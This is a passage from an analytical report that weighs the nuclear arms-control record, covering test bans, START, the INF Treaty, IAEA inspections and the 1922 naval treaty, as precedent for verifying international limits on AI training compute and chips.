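| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | No large exports of advanced chips to states outside the safeguards | NPT; New START in a footnote | The export rule; ideas for monitoring |
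| Scher's talk | Ban on large runs, monitored chips, ban on some research | American–Soviet agreements, NPT, biological and chemical weapons conventions, Montreal Protocol | Showing that governments have done similar things |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Example cap of 10^27 FLOP, with reporting of computation | IAEA | An agency to receive the reports |
| *AI Breakout Time* | A halt well short of the dangerous level | 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Time to respond to cheating |
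| Greenblatt's deal | Destruction of a fraction of all chips | None | None |

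## Does the record of nuclear verification support compute limits?

### The inspection dispute of 1963

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests largely because Moscow and Washington could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Early that year, Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven.

Both figures came out of bargaining. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that his government had insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year and had come down to eight to ten. He had hoped that Nikita Khrushchev would match this concession by raising the Soviet offer of two or three. Khrushchev, however, believed that an American ambassador had already mentioned two to four, which the ambassador denied. In April, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), the two Western governments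 proposed about 30 inspections over seven years. That is slightly more than four a year, so if the report was right, the gap had shrunk to little more than one inspection a year.

The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy on the way to a site, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against it. The two sides also disagreed about where to put unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory. Khrushchev had suggested three places, but Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the most earthquake-prone regions. Stations there would detect more tremors but do little to show which were earthquakes.

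Khrushchev then withdrew his consent to inspections. On 2 July, according to the Arms Control Association, he said that a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea was feasible because it would avoid the inspection issue. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on such a ban in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The 1963 treaty has a good compliance record partly because it left out the tests that were hardest to check. Any count of successful verification systems has the same bias, because it covers only agreements that governments made and omits proposals such as the comprehensive ban that failed in 1963.

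### Baker's three groups of treaties

Baker wrote his 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He sorted nuclear treaties into three groups and asked how parties checked compliance and how often the checks missed a serious violation.

| Group | Strongest system and its known record | Weaker predecessor and its known record |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation treaties | IAEA inspections with an Additional Protocol, which extends them beyond declared sites: detected undeclared activity in Iran | IAEA inspections of declared sites only: missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
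| American–Soviet (later Russian) arms limits | Data exchange, inspections and satellites under INF, START I and New START: one serious alleged violation, which the United States detected | Satellites and other remote methods alone, as in SALT I: several accusations, mostly ambiguous |
| Test bans | International Monitoring System: detected all six of North Korea's known tests | Governments' own sensors: one possible test in 1979, still disputed |

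His main finding is that the strongest widely used system in each group has had no known major failure, though some weaker predecessors failed. All the clear failures are in the nonproliferation group.

Under IAEA safeguards, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and install seals and cameras. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity from a declared site under these rules, but states could build secret facilities elsewhere. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting, and the outside world learned how far the programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War.

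The negotiators of the original IAEA inspection rules assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and thought wider access for inspectors was politically unacceptable. After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that adopts it, but many states have not. Even with this access, inspectors rely on others to tell them where to look. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies.

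The superpowers' inspectors had a narrower job. INF, START I and New START allowed each side between 10 and 28 inspections a year, only at declared sites. Inspectors mostly counted and measured. Teams of 30 foreign monitors also lived near three missile plants and checked large objects leaving the gates. Each side relied on satellites and, presumably, spies to find secret sites.

Test bans rely mostly on remote sensors. North Korea never signed the 1996 treaty, so its six tests show what the monitoring network can detect but not how well it deters a party from cheating.

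### What the record can and cannot show

A perfect record is weak evidence that verification works when few states have tried to cheat. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" because no state is known to have tried to build a secret nuclear fuel plant while under one. Neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to exceed a ratified ceiling by a large margin. A system that catches only half of all attempts to cheat would still have a perfect record half the time after one attempt, and one time in eight after three.

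Baker can also count only violations that became public. He argues that there are probably few others, because states want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige and so have reason to reveal them, although Israel and South Africa were slow to do so. This reasoning would be weaker for AI, since a government could benefit from a secret model for years.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out an opponent's cheating, even when it knows about it, because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, American statements that Moscow complied, which Baker partly relies on, would be too generous. But Ronald Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating several agreements, including SALT I and the treaty on missile defences, so Washington has not always been reluctant.

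The INF case shows that successful monitoring may not preserve a treaty. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after development began. Five years later, American officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100, under a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's former number. Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate because the United States probably found out before the missile gave Russia a substantial advantage, but the United States then left the treaty.

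Baker says verification is only one reason talks succeed or fail, and lists others, such as international tension and negotiators who misjudge each other's limits. In a later book, Vaynman, a political scientist, argues that leadership changes or social unrest can make an agreement possible, and that rivals who had expected deception then choose intensive monitoring.

### Baker's conditions for AI

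Baker applies the nuclear record to one kind of AI agreement, which would set rules for training that uses thousands of specialised chips and check compliance through mechanisms built into those chips. One such mechanism would be a log of the chip's activity that shows whether anyone has altered the log. He expects the main obstacles to be fear of spying, direct cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. He argues that preparation could make each "manageable", by which he means that governments adopted some nuclear system that faced a similar or greater difficulty, and it worked.

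He sets two conditions for this. Stakeholders would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips while protecting private data. They would also have to build an early, incomplete verification system, with enough legal flexibility to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

On spying, he points out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. New START inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile through a soft cover that hid the warheads' design. AI inspections could follow the same principle, but somebody would have to invent an equivalent cover for code and data.

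The case for starting with limited inspections comes from the history of nuclear verification. IAEA inspections covered only research and experimental reactors at first, then all declared nuclear facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, they were extended to undeclared facilities in many states. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles under the INF Treaty before they accepted them for long-range missiles. New IAEA powers that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer to spread than changes its members could approve by majority vote.

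Baker shows that governments have overcome each obstacle somewhere, though he does not show that one system could overcome all of them together. His best evidence on military secrecy comes from superpower inspections, but he bases his cost estimates on the IAEA, which does not inspect the superpowers' weapon bases.

Baker's appendix lists weaknesses in the comparison with AI. The destructive power of nuclear weapons was known before anybody negotiated verification, while some of AI's risks are still speculative. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to judge compliance from software or an AI model. The concentrated supply chain for chips, however, is an advantage for AI verification. Baker leaves open how many inspections AI would need and how much secret information they would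 have to reveal.

### What inspections would cost

Baker compares the number of inspections for AI with the number carried out by the IAEA, which was about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres in the world at that time range from 100 to 1,000, and fewer had advanced AI chips. At the IAEA's rate, inspectors could have visited each one several times a year.

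He also estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a serious violation requires *M* chips out of a total of *N*, and inspectors check chips at random. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one of the *M*, they need

*F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

checks a year, where *F* is how many times a year they repeat the exercise. For a 90% chance, this is roughly 2.3 × *F* × *N*/*M*. Baker assumes a huge stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. The answer is 58,000 to 580,000 checks. By his figures, the IAEA examines about 165,000 items a year, so the higher number is about 3.5 times as many.

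He assumes that nuclear plants stop for two days a year for inspections, which reduces world output by about 0.002%. For AI, he assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day and, to be conservative, that chips produce all of world output, which gives a loss of 0.006%.

These favourable results depend on how large a violation inspectors have to catch. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at full rated speed would perform about 3×10^26 FLOP, close to the largest training runs of 2025. At that speed, 32 H100s would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year. The table applies Baker's formula to the 18.9 million AI chips that the think tank CSIS estimated for the United States and China in 2025, treating them all as H100s.

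| Chips in a year-long violation | Training they could do | Random checks needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3×10^27 FLOP | about 430 |
| 10,000 | 3×10^26 FLOP | about 4,350 |
| 32 | 10^24 FLOP | about 1.36 million |

At the MIRI cap, inspectors would examine about one chip in fourteen, and on Baker's assumption the checks would use about 2% of all chip time. Scher and colleagues would rely on continuous monitoring, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of their scheme's overhead. It does mean that Baker's reassurance about overhead applies to a cap near the largest current runs and doesn't carry over to a low one.

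Baker warns against treating his estimates as robust predictions. He assumes that consumer chips cannot be used to evade the rules and that inspectors can check chip factories without stopping production. He also leaves out the cost of building verification mechanisms into chips.

### Progress on the two conditions

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, and elsewhere published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside them, either taps that intercept data passing between chips or sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

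The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. Many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress, but they found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified. Their working paper had not been formally peer-reviewed, and it covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Verifying MIRI's cap would require detecting far smaller uses.

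Two studies from 2026 narrow the problem further but do not solve it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that checks on chip use work only to the extent that they cover the world's relevant chips, and leaves open how many they could cover. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses technical feasibility but sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are prominent in Baker's history of the nuclear negotiations.

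Until verification methods work, Scher and colleagues propose switching off any chips that nobody can verify, with inspectors or approved devices confirming that they stay off. This avoids most of the technical problem but would cost far more than anything in Baker's estimates.

There is less to report on the early partial system. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed pilot programmes among future tasks, and suggested voluntary commitments by companies and collaboration with government AI safety institutes.

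### Why transparency can cost security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states may fail to reach an agreement even when they have a good way to check compliance. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating likely to be detected. But the same access may also reveal weaknesses, and the monitored state has to believe that its rival will not exploit them. If no level of access meets both needs, the two states keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off.

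They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. Without any inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a failed effort from outside. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding conflict or an arms race. *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it becomes armed than if the deal collapses, and *k* is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ measures how much the states value the future. The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

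Suppose, for illustration, that δ is close to 1, λ is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If *G* is 50, the deal holds as long as τ is at least a third, and if *G* is 100, τ has to be at least about 89%. If *G* is 120, the deal fails even if detection is certain, because a secret effort may succeed before the other state can respond. A government that expected AI to bring a decisive and lasting advantage would be in this position.

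Inspections raise the chance of detection, but in the model they can also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical cases:

- Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections of his palaces would have revealed how to reach him.
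- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, without inspections. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which did need inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.
- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor alone. The INF Treaty was an exception, because its missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that they could not accept such inspections on their own territory.

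The INF talks succeeded after negotiators redesigned the inspections. The Americans proposed access to a single missile plant and a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This is good evidence for Baker's hope that better methods can reduce fear of spying. But a missile plant produces a few types of large object, while a data centre may use the same chips for banned training, commercial work and military analysis.

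### Daley's feedback loop

Daley starts from the 1963 dispute and builds on Coe and Vaynman. His reference case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. AI laboratories and cloud providers would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two countries would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach.

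Daley chose declarations over a cap because they require less of governments. Even so, he assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and that both would rather avoid a costly emergency effort to catch up. He does not claim to show that they think this way. Some nuclear agreements also rested partly on rough equality between the parties, which he says may not exist in an AI race.

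Daley warns that evidence of a state's compliance often reveals its secrets. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know which chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Daley places AI data centres between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biological plants, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

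Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records, might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments. Before handing over data, a government would have to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from it.

Finally, Daley warns that technical experts cannot decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which covers the idea that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but nobody could be sure how practical the method was, so opponents of a comprehensive test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold.

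He thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks renew the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could even make agreement less likely, since more powerful analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data.

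The 1963 talks fit this loop only partly. Fear of spying limited the Soviet offer, which Moscow later withdrew. But the American demand fell from at least 12 inspections a year to about four, when the loop should have made it rise. In the INF talks, a better design ended the deadlock. Daley supports each warning with history or scholarship, but he offers no case in which the whole loop occurred. The loop is therefore better read as a risk for negotiators to plan for than as a regular pattern.

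Daley's proposals aim to slow the loop. He wants monitoring that is "filterable", meaning that it separates proof of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what monitors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley says it remains conjecture whether anyone could do this against a hostile government. He also wants independent teams to test claims about evasion and report how uncertain their results are, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that checks are useless.

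### Where Baker and Daley disagree

Baker and Daley both think verification cannot create the will to agree, and they recommend similar first steps. Baker wants a partial system that governments can extend, and Daley wants joint tests in short cycles before negotiating positions become fixed.

Baker and Daley disagree mainly about what better technology would do. Baker takes the obstacles one at a time and argues that privacy-preserving checks would reduce the fear of spying to a level that governments have accepted before. Daley thinks progress on one obstacle can make another worse. The INF sensor is evidence for Baker's view, though it had to detect only one fact about each missile. Daley's worry is most plausible for a general log of chip activity, which would hold far more information.

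Baker and Daley mostly answer different questions, though. Baker asks whether checks on AI could be about as reliable and affordable as those that worked for nuclear weapons. Daley asks who would decide that the checks were good enough. Even if Baker is right about the methods, governments could still reject them, as they did inspections in 1963. Neither argument settles whether a FLOP limit reduces the danger, a question Baker and colleagues leave to separate work.

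Baker and Daley also differ on how quickly verification has to work. Baker mostly counts whether a violation was detected, and by that measure the five years the United States took to accuse Russia over its missile were tolerable. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run after the model has been built and copied provides information but no warning. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, inspectors who sampled chips once a year would usually arrive too late. Daley therefore wants evidence from the chips during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

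## What do the citations leave out of the nuclear record?

Baker mostly asked how well governments verified compliance with their nuclear agreements. Critics say that people who cite the treaties as precedents for AI tend to skip how long the agreements lasted and what they did to the weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* article in Minval argues that the analogy makes nuclear governance look better than it was. The histories of the treaties support much of this criticism, though some citations hold up better than others.

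### What the test bans changed

After the 1963 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain permanently stopped testing in the air, in space and under water, but they did not test less. About two-thirds of the 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, and about two-thirds of the 715 Soviet tests between 1949 and 1990, came after August 1963. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

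The 1963 treaty supports the claim that rivals can agree to give up an activity and keep their word, but it is a poor precedent for slowing down a technology, because weapon designers moved their tests underground and kept working.

The 150-kiloton cap of 1974 is the model for MIRI's training cap. Scher and colleagues credit it with hindering bigger "city buster" warheads "at least somewhat", but designers had already been moving to smaller warheads for years. The most powerful American bomb, about 25 megatons, dated from around 1960 and left service in 1976 with no successor of that size.

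By 1974 both superpowers had good reasons to want smaller, more accurate warheads, whatever the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed them to test. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so several small warheads destroy more area than one large warhead of the same total energy. Ten 40-kiloton warheads release 0.4 megatons in total but destroy about as much area as a single 1.3-megaton warhead. Accuracy matters even more against a hardened target such as a missile silo, where halving the miss distance is worth about an eightfold increase in yield.

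The cap didn't stop the United States from introducing larger weapons either. These included the B83 bomb (1983, about 1.2 megatons by public estimates), the W87 missile warhead (1986, about 300 kilotons) and the W88 (1988, about 455 kilotons). Designers could test a weapon at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. The treaty did end explosions like the American test of 1971, which released nearly five megatons under an Alaskan island, and it must have made designers less sure of their largest weapons. The phrase "at least somewhat" is therefore barely defensible.

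The superpowers gave up large nuclear tests when large warheads were losing their appeal, but AI developers still want training runs far larger than MIRI's cap. This difference weakens the parallel between limits on nuclear tests and a cap on training.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a numerical cap prevents disputes over wording. The cap on test yields did, but the American and Soviet governments spent much of the 1980s arguing over how to measure those yields. Both sides had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit until the treaty became binding. The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded it, but many seismologists disagreed. Tremors lose less strength in the old, hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada, so a formula based on American tests overstated the Soviet yields. In 1988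 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion on its own territory, and stricter verification rules followed in 1990.

Soviet and American scientists settled much of their dispute over the size of nuclear tests by measuring at close range. A limit in FLOP might cause a similar dispute if inspectors had to estimate the size of a training run from outside, for instance from a site's power use.

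The comprehensive test ban of 1996 is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China, the United States (whose Senate rejected it in 1999) and Russia (which withdrew its ratification in 2023). Yet there were more than 2,000 tests in the half-century before the treaty and have been about ten since, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty cannot explain the whole decline, since the major powers had mostly stopped testing before they signed and could rely on decades of data and powerful computers. Still, the test ban with the weakest legal standing has coincided with the least testing, which counts against judging a precedent by whether governments ratified it.

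### What grew under the ceilings

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, as the United States and the Soviet Union were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each missile in 496 submarine tubes. Those 1,046 launchers held roughly 6,600 warheads, more than START I later allowed each side for its whole long-range force. The Soviet Union built 308 heavy missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each, or about 3,000 in total.

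SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so putting several warheads on each missile did not violate it. The United States had begun doing this before it signed the agreement in 1972, and because it led in the technology, it saw little reason to ban it. START I limited the warheads themselves nineteen years later.

How much the growth in warheads under SALT I matters depends on what a writer cites the treaty for. Scher and colleagues cite it only for the promise not to interfere with satellites, which that growth does not affect. Scher's broader claim, that American and Soviet agreements reduced stockpiles, fits START I reasonably well, but both arsenals grew under SALT I.

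The ceilings have also had shorter and more broken lives than the word "precedent" suggests.

| Ceiling | Signed | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1972–1977 | Both sides went on observing it informally for some years |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never | Both sides said they would respect it; the United States stopped in 1986 |
| START I | 1991 | 1994–2009 | Both sides completed the cuts by 2001 |
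| START II | 1993 | Never | Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 2003–2011 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2010 | 2011–2026 | It expired without a successor |

No ceiling on long-range forces was legally binding between 1977 and 1994, a period that included some of the worst years of the Cold War. Two of the six agreements never took effect. President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on one of them, SALT II, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

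New START ran for its full ten years and the five-year extension its text permitted, so letting it end did not violate it, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* attributes the treaty's end to the Trump administration's decision to declare it over. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says efforts to extend the treaty failed mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough as China's grew.

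Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to show restraint in the coming years. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, in part by deploying more long-range weapons. Perry World House adds that France plans to enlarge its arsenal too, and that the 2026 review conference of the NPT ended without an agreed document.

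For AI, how long these agreements lasted may matter more than how they ended. START I and New START each lasted 15 years, longer than any other ceiling in the table. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Only the 1963 test ban, now 63 years old, is a precedent of that length, and it banned something the parties found they could do without.

### Errors in the MIRI notes

Scher and colleagues say exactly what they take from each treaty, so their claims are easier to check than those of most people who cite nuclear history. The table tests some of these claims.

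| Statement in the draft | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| The 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons | Correct for weapon tests |
| The cap somewhat hindered "city buster" warheads | Weakly true |
| The 1922 naval treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships | Correct, though many were old or still unfinished |
| START I made each side phase out more than 4,000 warheads | Correct under the treaty's counting rules |
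| START I limited the size of nuclear "stockpiles" | Wrong; it limited deployed long-range weapons |
| INF, START I, START II and New START left verification to the parties | Fair as a description of the texts, but START II never took effect |
| The draft's Executive Council copies "the NPT's Board of Governors" | Wrong; the board belongs to the IAEA |
| Taiwan follows the NPT "without having signed it" | Wrong; the government in Taipei signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970 |

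The warhead figure for START I is right. In the data exchanged for the treaty, the United States had 10,563 attributed warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271 as of September 1990, so reaching 6,000 required cuts of 4,563 and 4,271.

The word "stockpiles" is a more serious error than it looks, because START I did not require either side to dismantle a single warhead. A warhead taken off a missile could go into storage, and the treaty did not cover the thousands of short-range weapons. According to declassified US government figures, the total American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994, the year START I entered into force. Much of that reduction came from decisions that President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 without a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with cuts of his own. START I therefore does not show that a treaty can halve a dangerous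 stock, because governments made those cuts mostly on their own.

The mistake about the Board of Governors hides a difference that would matter to a third country. The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides by vote, with no vetoes. The draft's council would begin with two members, each able to block any decision, which makes it more like the permanent membership of the UN Security Council than the IAEA's board.

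Scher and colleagues discuss Taiwan because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan now accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they hope that it could join an AI agreement in a similarly informal way. But Taiwan also had a fledgling nuclear weapons programme, which, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article, it gave up after intense American pressure. Washington offered protection and access to its market, and threatened to withdraw military support. This leverage worked alongside the arrangement, and an AI treaty that copied the arrangement would need similar leverage.

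None of these errors is serious enough to invalidate the draft. They tend to make the record look tidier than it was, but the naval and START I figures are correct.

### How much credit the nuclear order deserves

The *Foreign Affairs* article is about two achievements people often credit to nuclear governance: few countries have the bomb, and nobody has used it since 1945.

The article argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was often not the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, although President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 might within a decade, and nearly every state belongs to the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria, and Libya yielded to the United States and Britain. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil turned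 away from it after becoming democracies, and as apartheid was ending, South Africa dismantled the six warheads it had built. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb, and the non-proliferation regime could do little to stop them. China and France, which the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, joined the treaty only in 1992.

Israel is a weak example of the treaty failing, because it is generally thought to have had a usable weapon by 1967, before the NPT was open for signature. The treaty may also have helped in South Korea and Taiwan, even if pressure mattered more, since it gave Washington a standard to hold them to. A weaker version of the article's point still holds, which is that a record of 191 members does not show how much the rule itself achieved.

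The article's evidence for the second achievement comes mainly from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when, it says, the superpowers were one or two decisions from war. It cites the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who described Khrushchev's plan to put missiles in Cuba as a badly planned gamble. American planners prepared an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces on the island. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters carrying nuclear weapons were sent to escort it home. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, takes its headline from the warning that luck can run out.

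The crisis came before any of the test bans or ceilings, so it is not evidence that they failed. A better example for the article would be September 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty correctly judged the report to be an error. By then the superpowers had been signing arms control agreements for twenty years.

This argument most weakens sweeping claims, such as Miotti's remark that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. It barely affects Article IV of MIRI's draft, which cites the 1974 treaty as a model for the form of a rule and does not claim that test bans kept the peace.

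The article also notes that governments acted on their fear of nuclear weapons after seeing what the weapons did in 1945, and that AI has had no comparable moment. The 1963 treaty came ten months after the Cuban crisis, and fallout from Bikini had already made testing unpopular. The article does not recommend waiting for an AI equivalent, because the harm would be too great. Supporters of an AI treaty therefore have to persuade governments to act on a danger they have not yet experienced, which the nuclear powers never had to do.

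### Did limits need parity?

The citations also leave out the balance of power between the parties. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that the nuclear rivals accepted limits only once they had reached parity, or at least mutual vulnerability. Before that point, the leading state would not want to give up its lead, nor would the trailing state want to make its inferiority permanent.

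In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* says that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, and that China has recently seen calls for an AI slowdown the same way. Cooperation on nonproliferation came only years later, after a series of incidents and near-misses.

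SALT I also fits, though less neatly. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each side could tell itself that it was not behind. The unequal launcher numbers still caused political trouble in the United States. Congress passed an amendment, sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson, asking that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union, and later ceilings were equal. Parity here was as much a demand of American domestic politics as a fact about the weapons.

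There are also clear exceptions:

- In 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 4,000, and they still agreed to the test ban. The Soviet Union could already do terrible damage in return, so this counts against parity as a condition but not against mutual vulnerability.
- Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The parties ended up equal, at zero, after very unequal sacrifices.
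- The NPT gives five states a privilege that it denies to everyone else. Most countries accepted it anyway, some of them under pressure.
- The 1922 naval treaty set openly unequal ceilings. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

The naval treaty is the most useful of these because it set a ceiling among rivals who knew they were unequal. Japan accepted three-fifths of the British and American tonnage, partly because those two powers promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew how low Japan would go. The naval powers then competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, much as the superpowers later competed in warheads. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave,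 and the limits ended two years later.

Unequal limits are possible, but the side with the smaller share has a continuing reason to leave. The 1922 naval treaty, which set such limits, lasted about fourteen years.

The parity argument is a much stronger objection to a chip ceiling than to a training cap. Scher and colleagues estimate an American lead in AI of about six months, which is close to parity by the standards of 1946. A training cap would also set the same limit for both countries, far below what either can already do. Chips are less evenly divided. On CSIS's 2025 estimates, a ceiling that froze both stocks would hold China to about a third of the American level, and Japan found three-fifths hard to live with. A ceiling that set both stocks equal would require the United States to give up more than two-thirds of its chips or let China triple its own.

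For AI, mutual vulnerability would depend on governments sharing MIRI's fear of superintelligence, whereas the superpowers did not need to persuade each other that hydrogen bombs worked.

### Ceilings among three powers

New START's expiry has produced a version of the parity problem that Cold War negotiators never faced. China had about 200 nuclear warheads in 2020, has about 600 now and could have 1,000 by 2030, according to Pentagon figures cited by Brookings. Brookings argues that ceilings assumed two nearly equal powers, and that equal ceilings for three have no "stable resting point". Washington will not let Russia and China each match its arsenal, because together they would have twice as many warheads as the United States. Moscow and Beijing will not accept a combined total smaller than that of the United States, Britain and France.

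If the United States, Russia and China each had New START's 1,550 warheads, the United States would face 3,100. If Russia and China had 775 each, Russia would give up half of what New START allowed, and the two together would have 1,550 against about 2,050 for the United States, Britain and France, since Britain and France have roughly 500 between them. Unequal ceilings could in principle overcome both refusals. For instance, Russia and the United States might keep 1,550 each and China 600, which would give Russia and China 2,150 against the same western total. But China would have to promise to stay below two-fifths of the American level, and Russia would have to rely on Chinese warheads to match the western total. Brookings thinks that binding limits would not last without political alignment and better verification, neither of which exists now.

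Perry World House also doubts that anyone can adapt the superpower model to three nuclear peers. It adds that polarised politics in the Western democracies or strongman rule elsewhere could prevent a treaty or wreck one after signature. The Senate postponed its vote on SALT II and rejected the comprehensive test ban, which shows how much of this trouble is domestic. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent work, and that governments should do it before aiming for international frameworks.

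The three-power problem is, for now, worse for nuclear weapons than for AI, where the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. In this one respect, AI in 2026 resembles the nuclear world of 1972 more than today's nuclear world does. Allies could still complicate an agreement between the two countries. If the United States and China negotiated a ceiling on chips, China would want to know whether chips in Europe, Japan or the Gulf states counted toward the American total, just as Moscow has long wanted to count British and French warheads.

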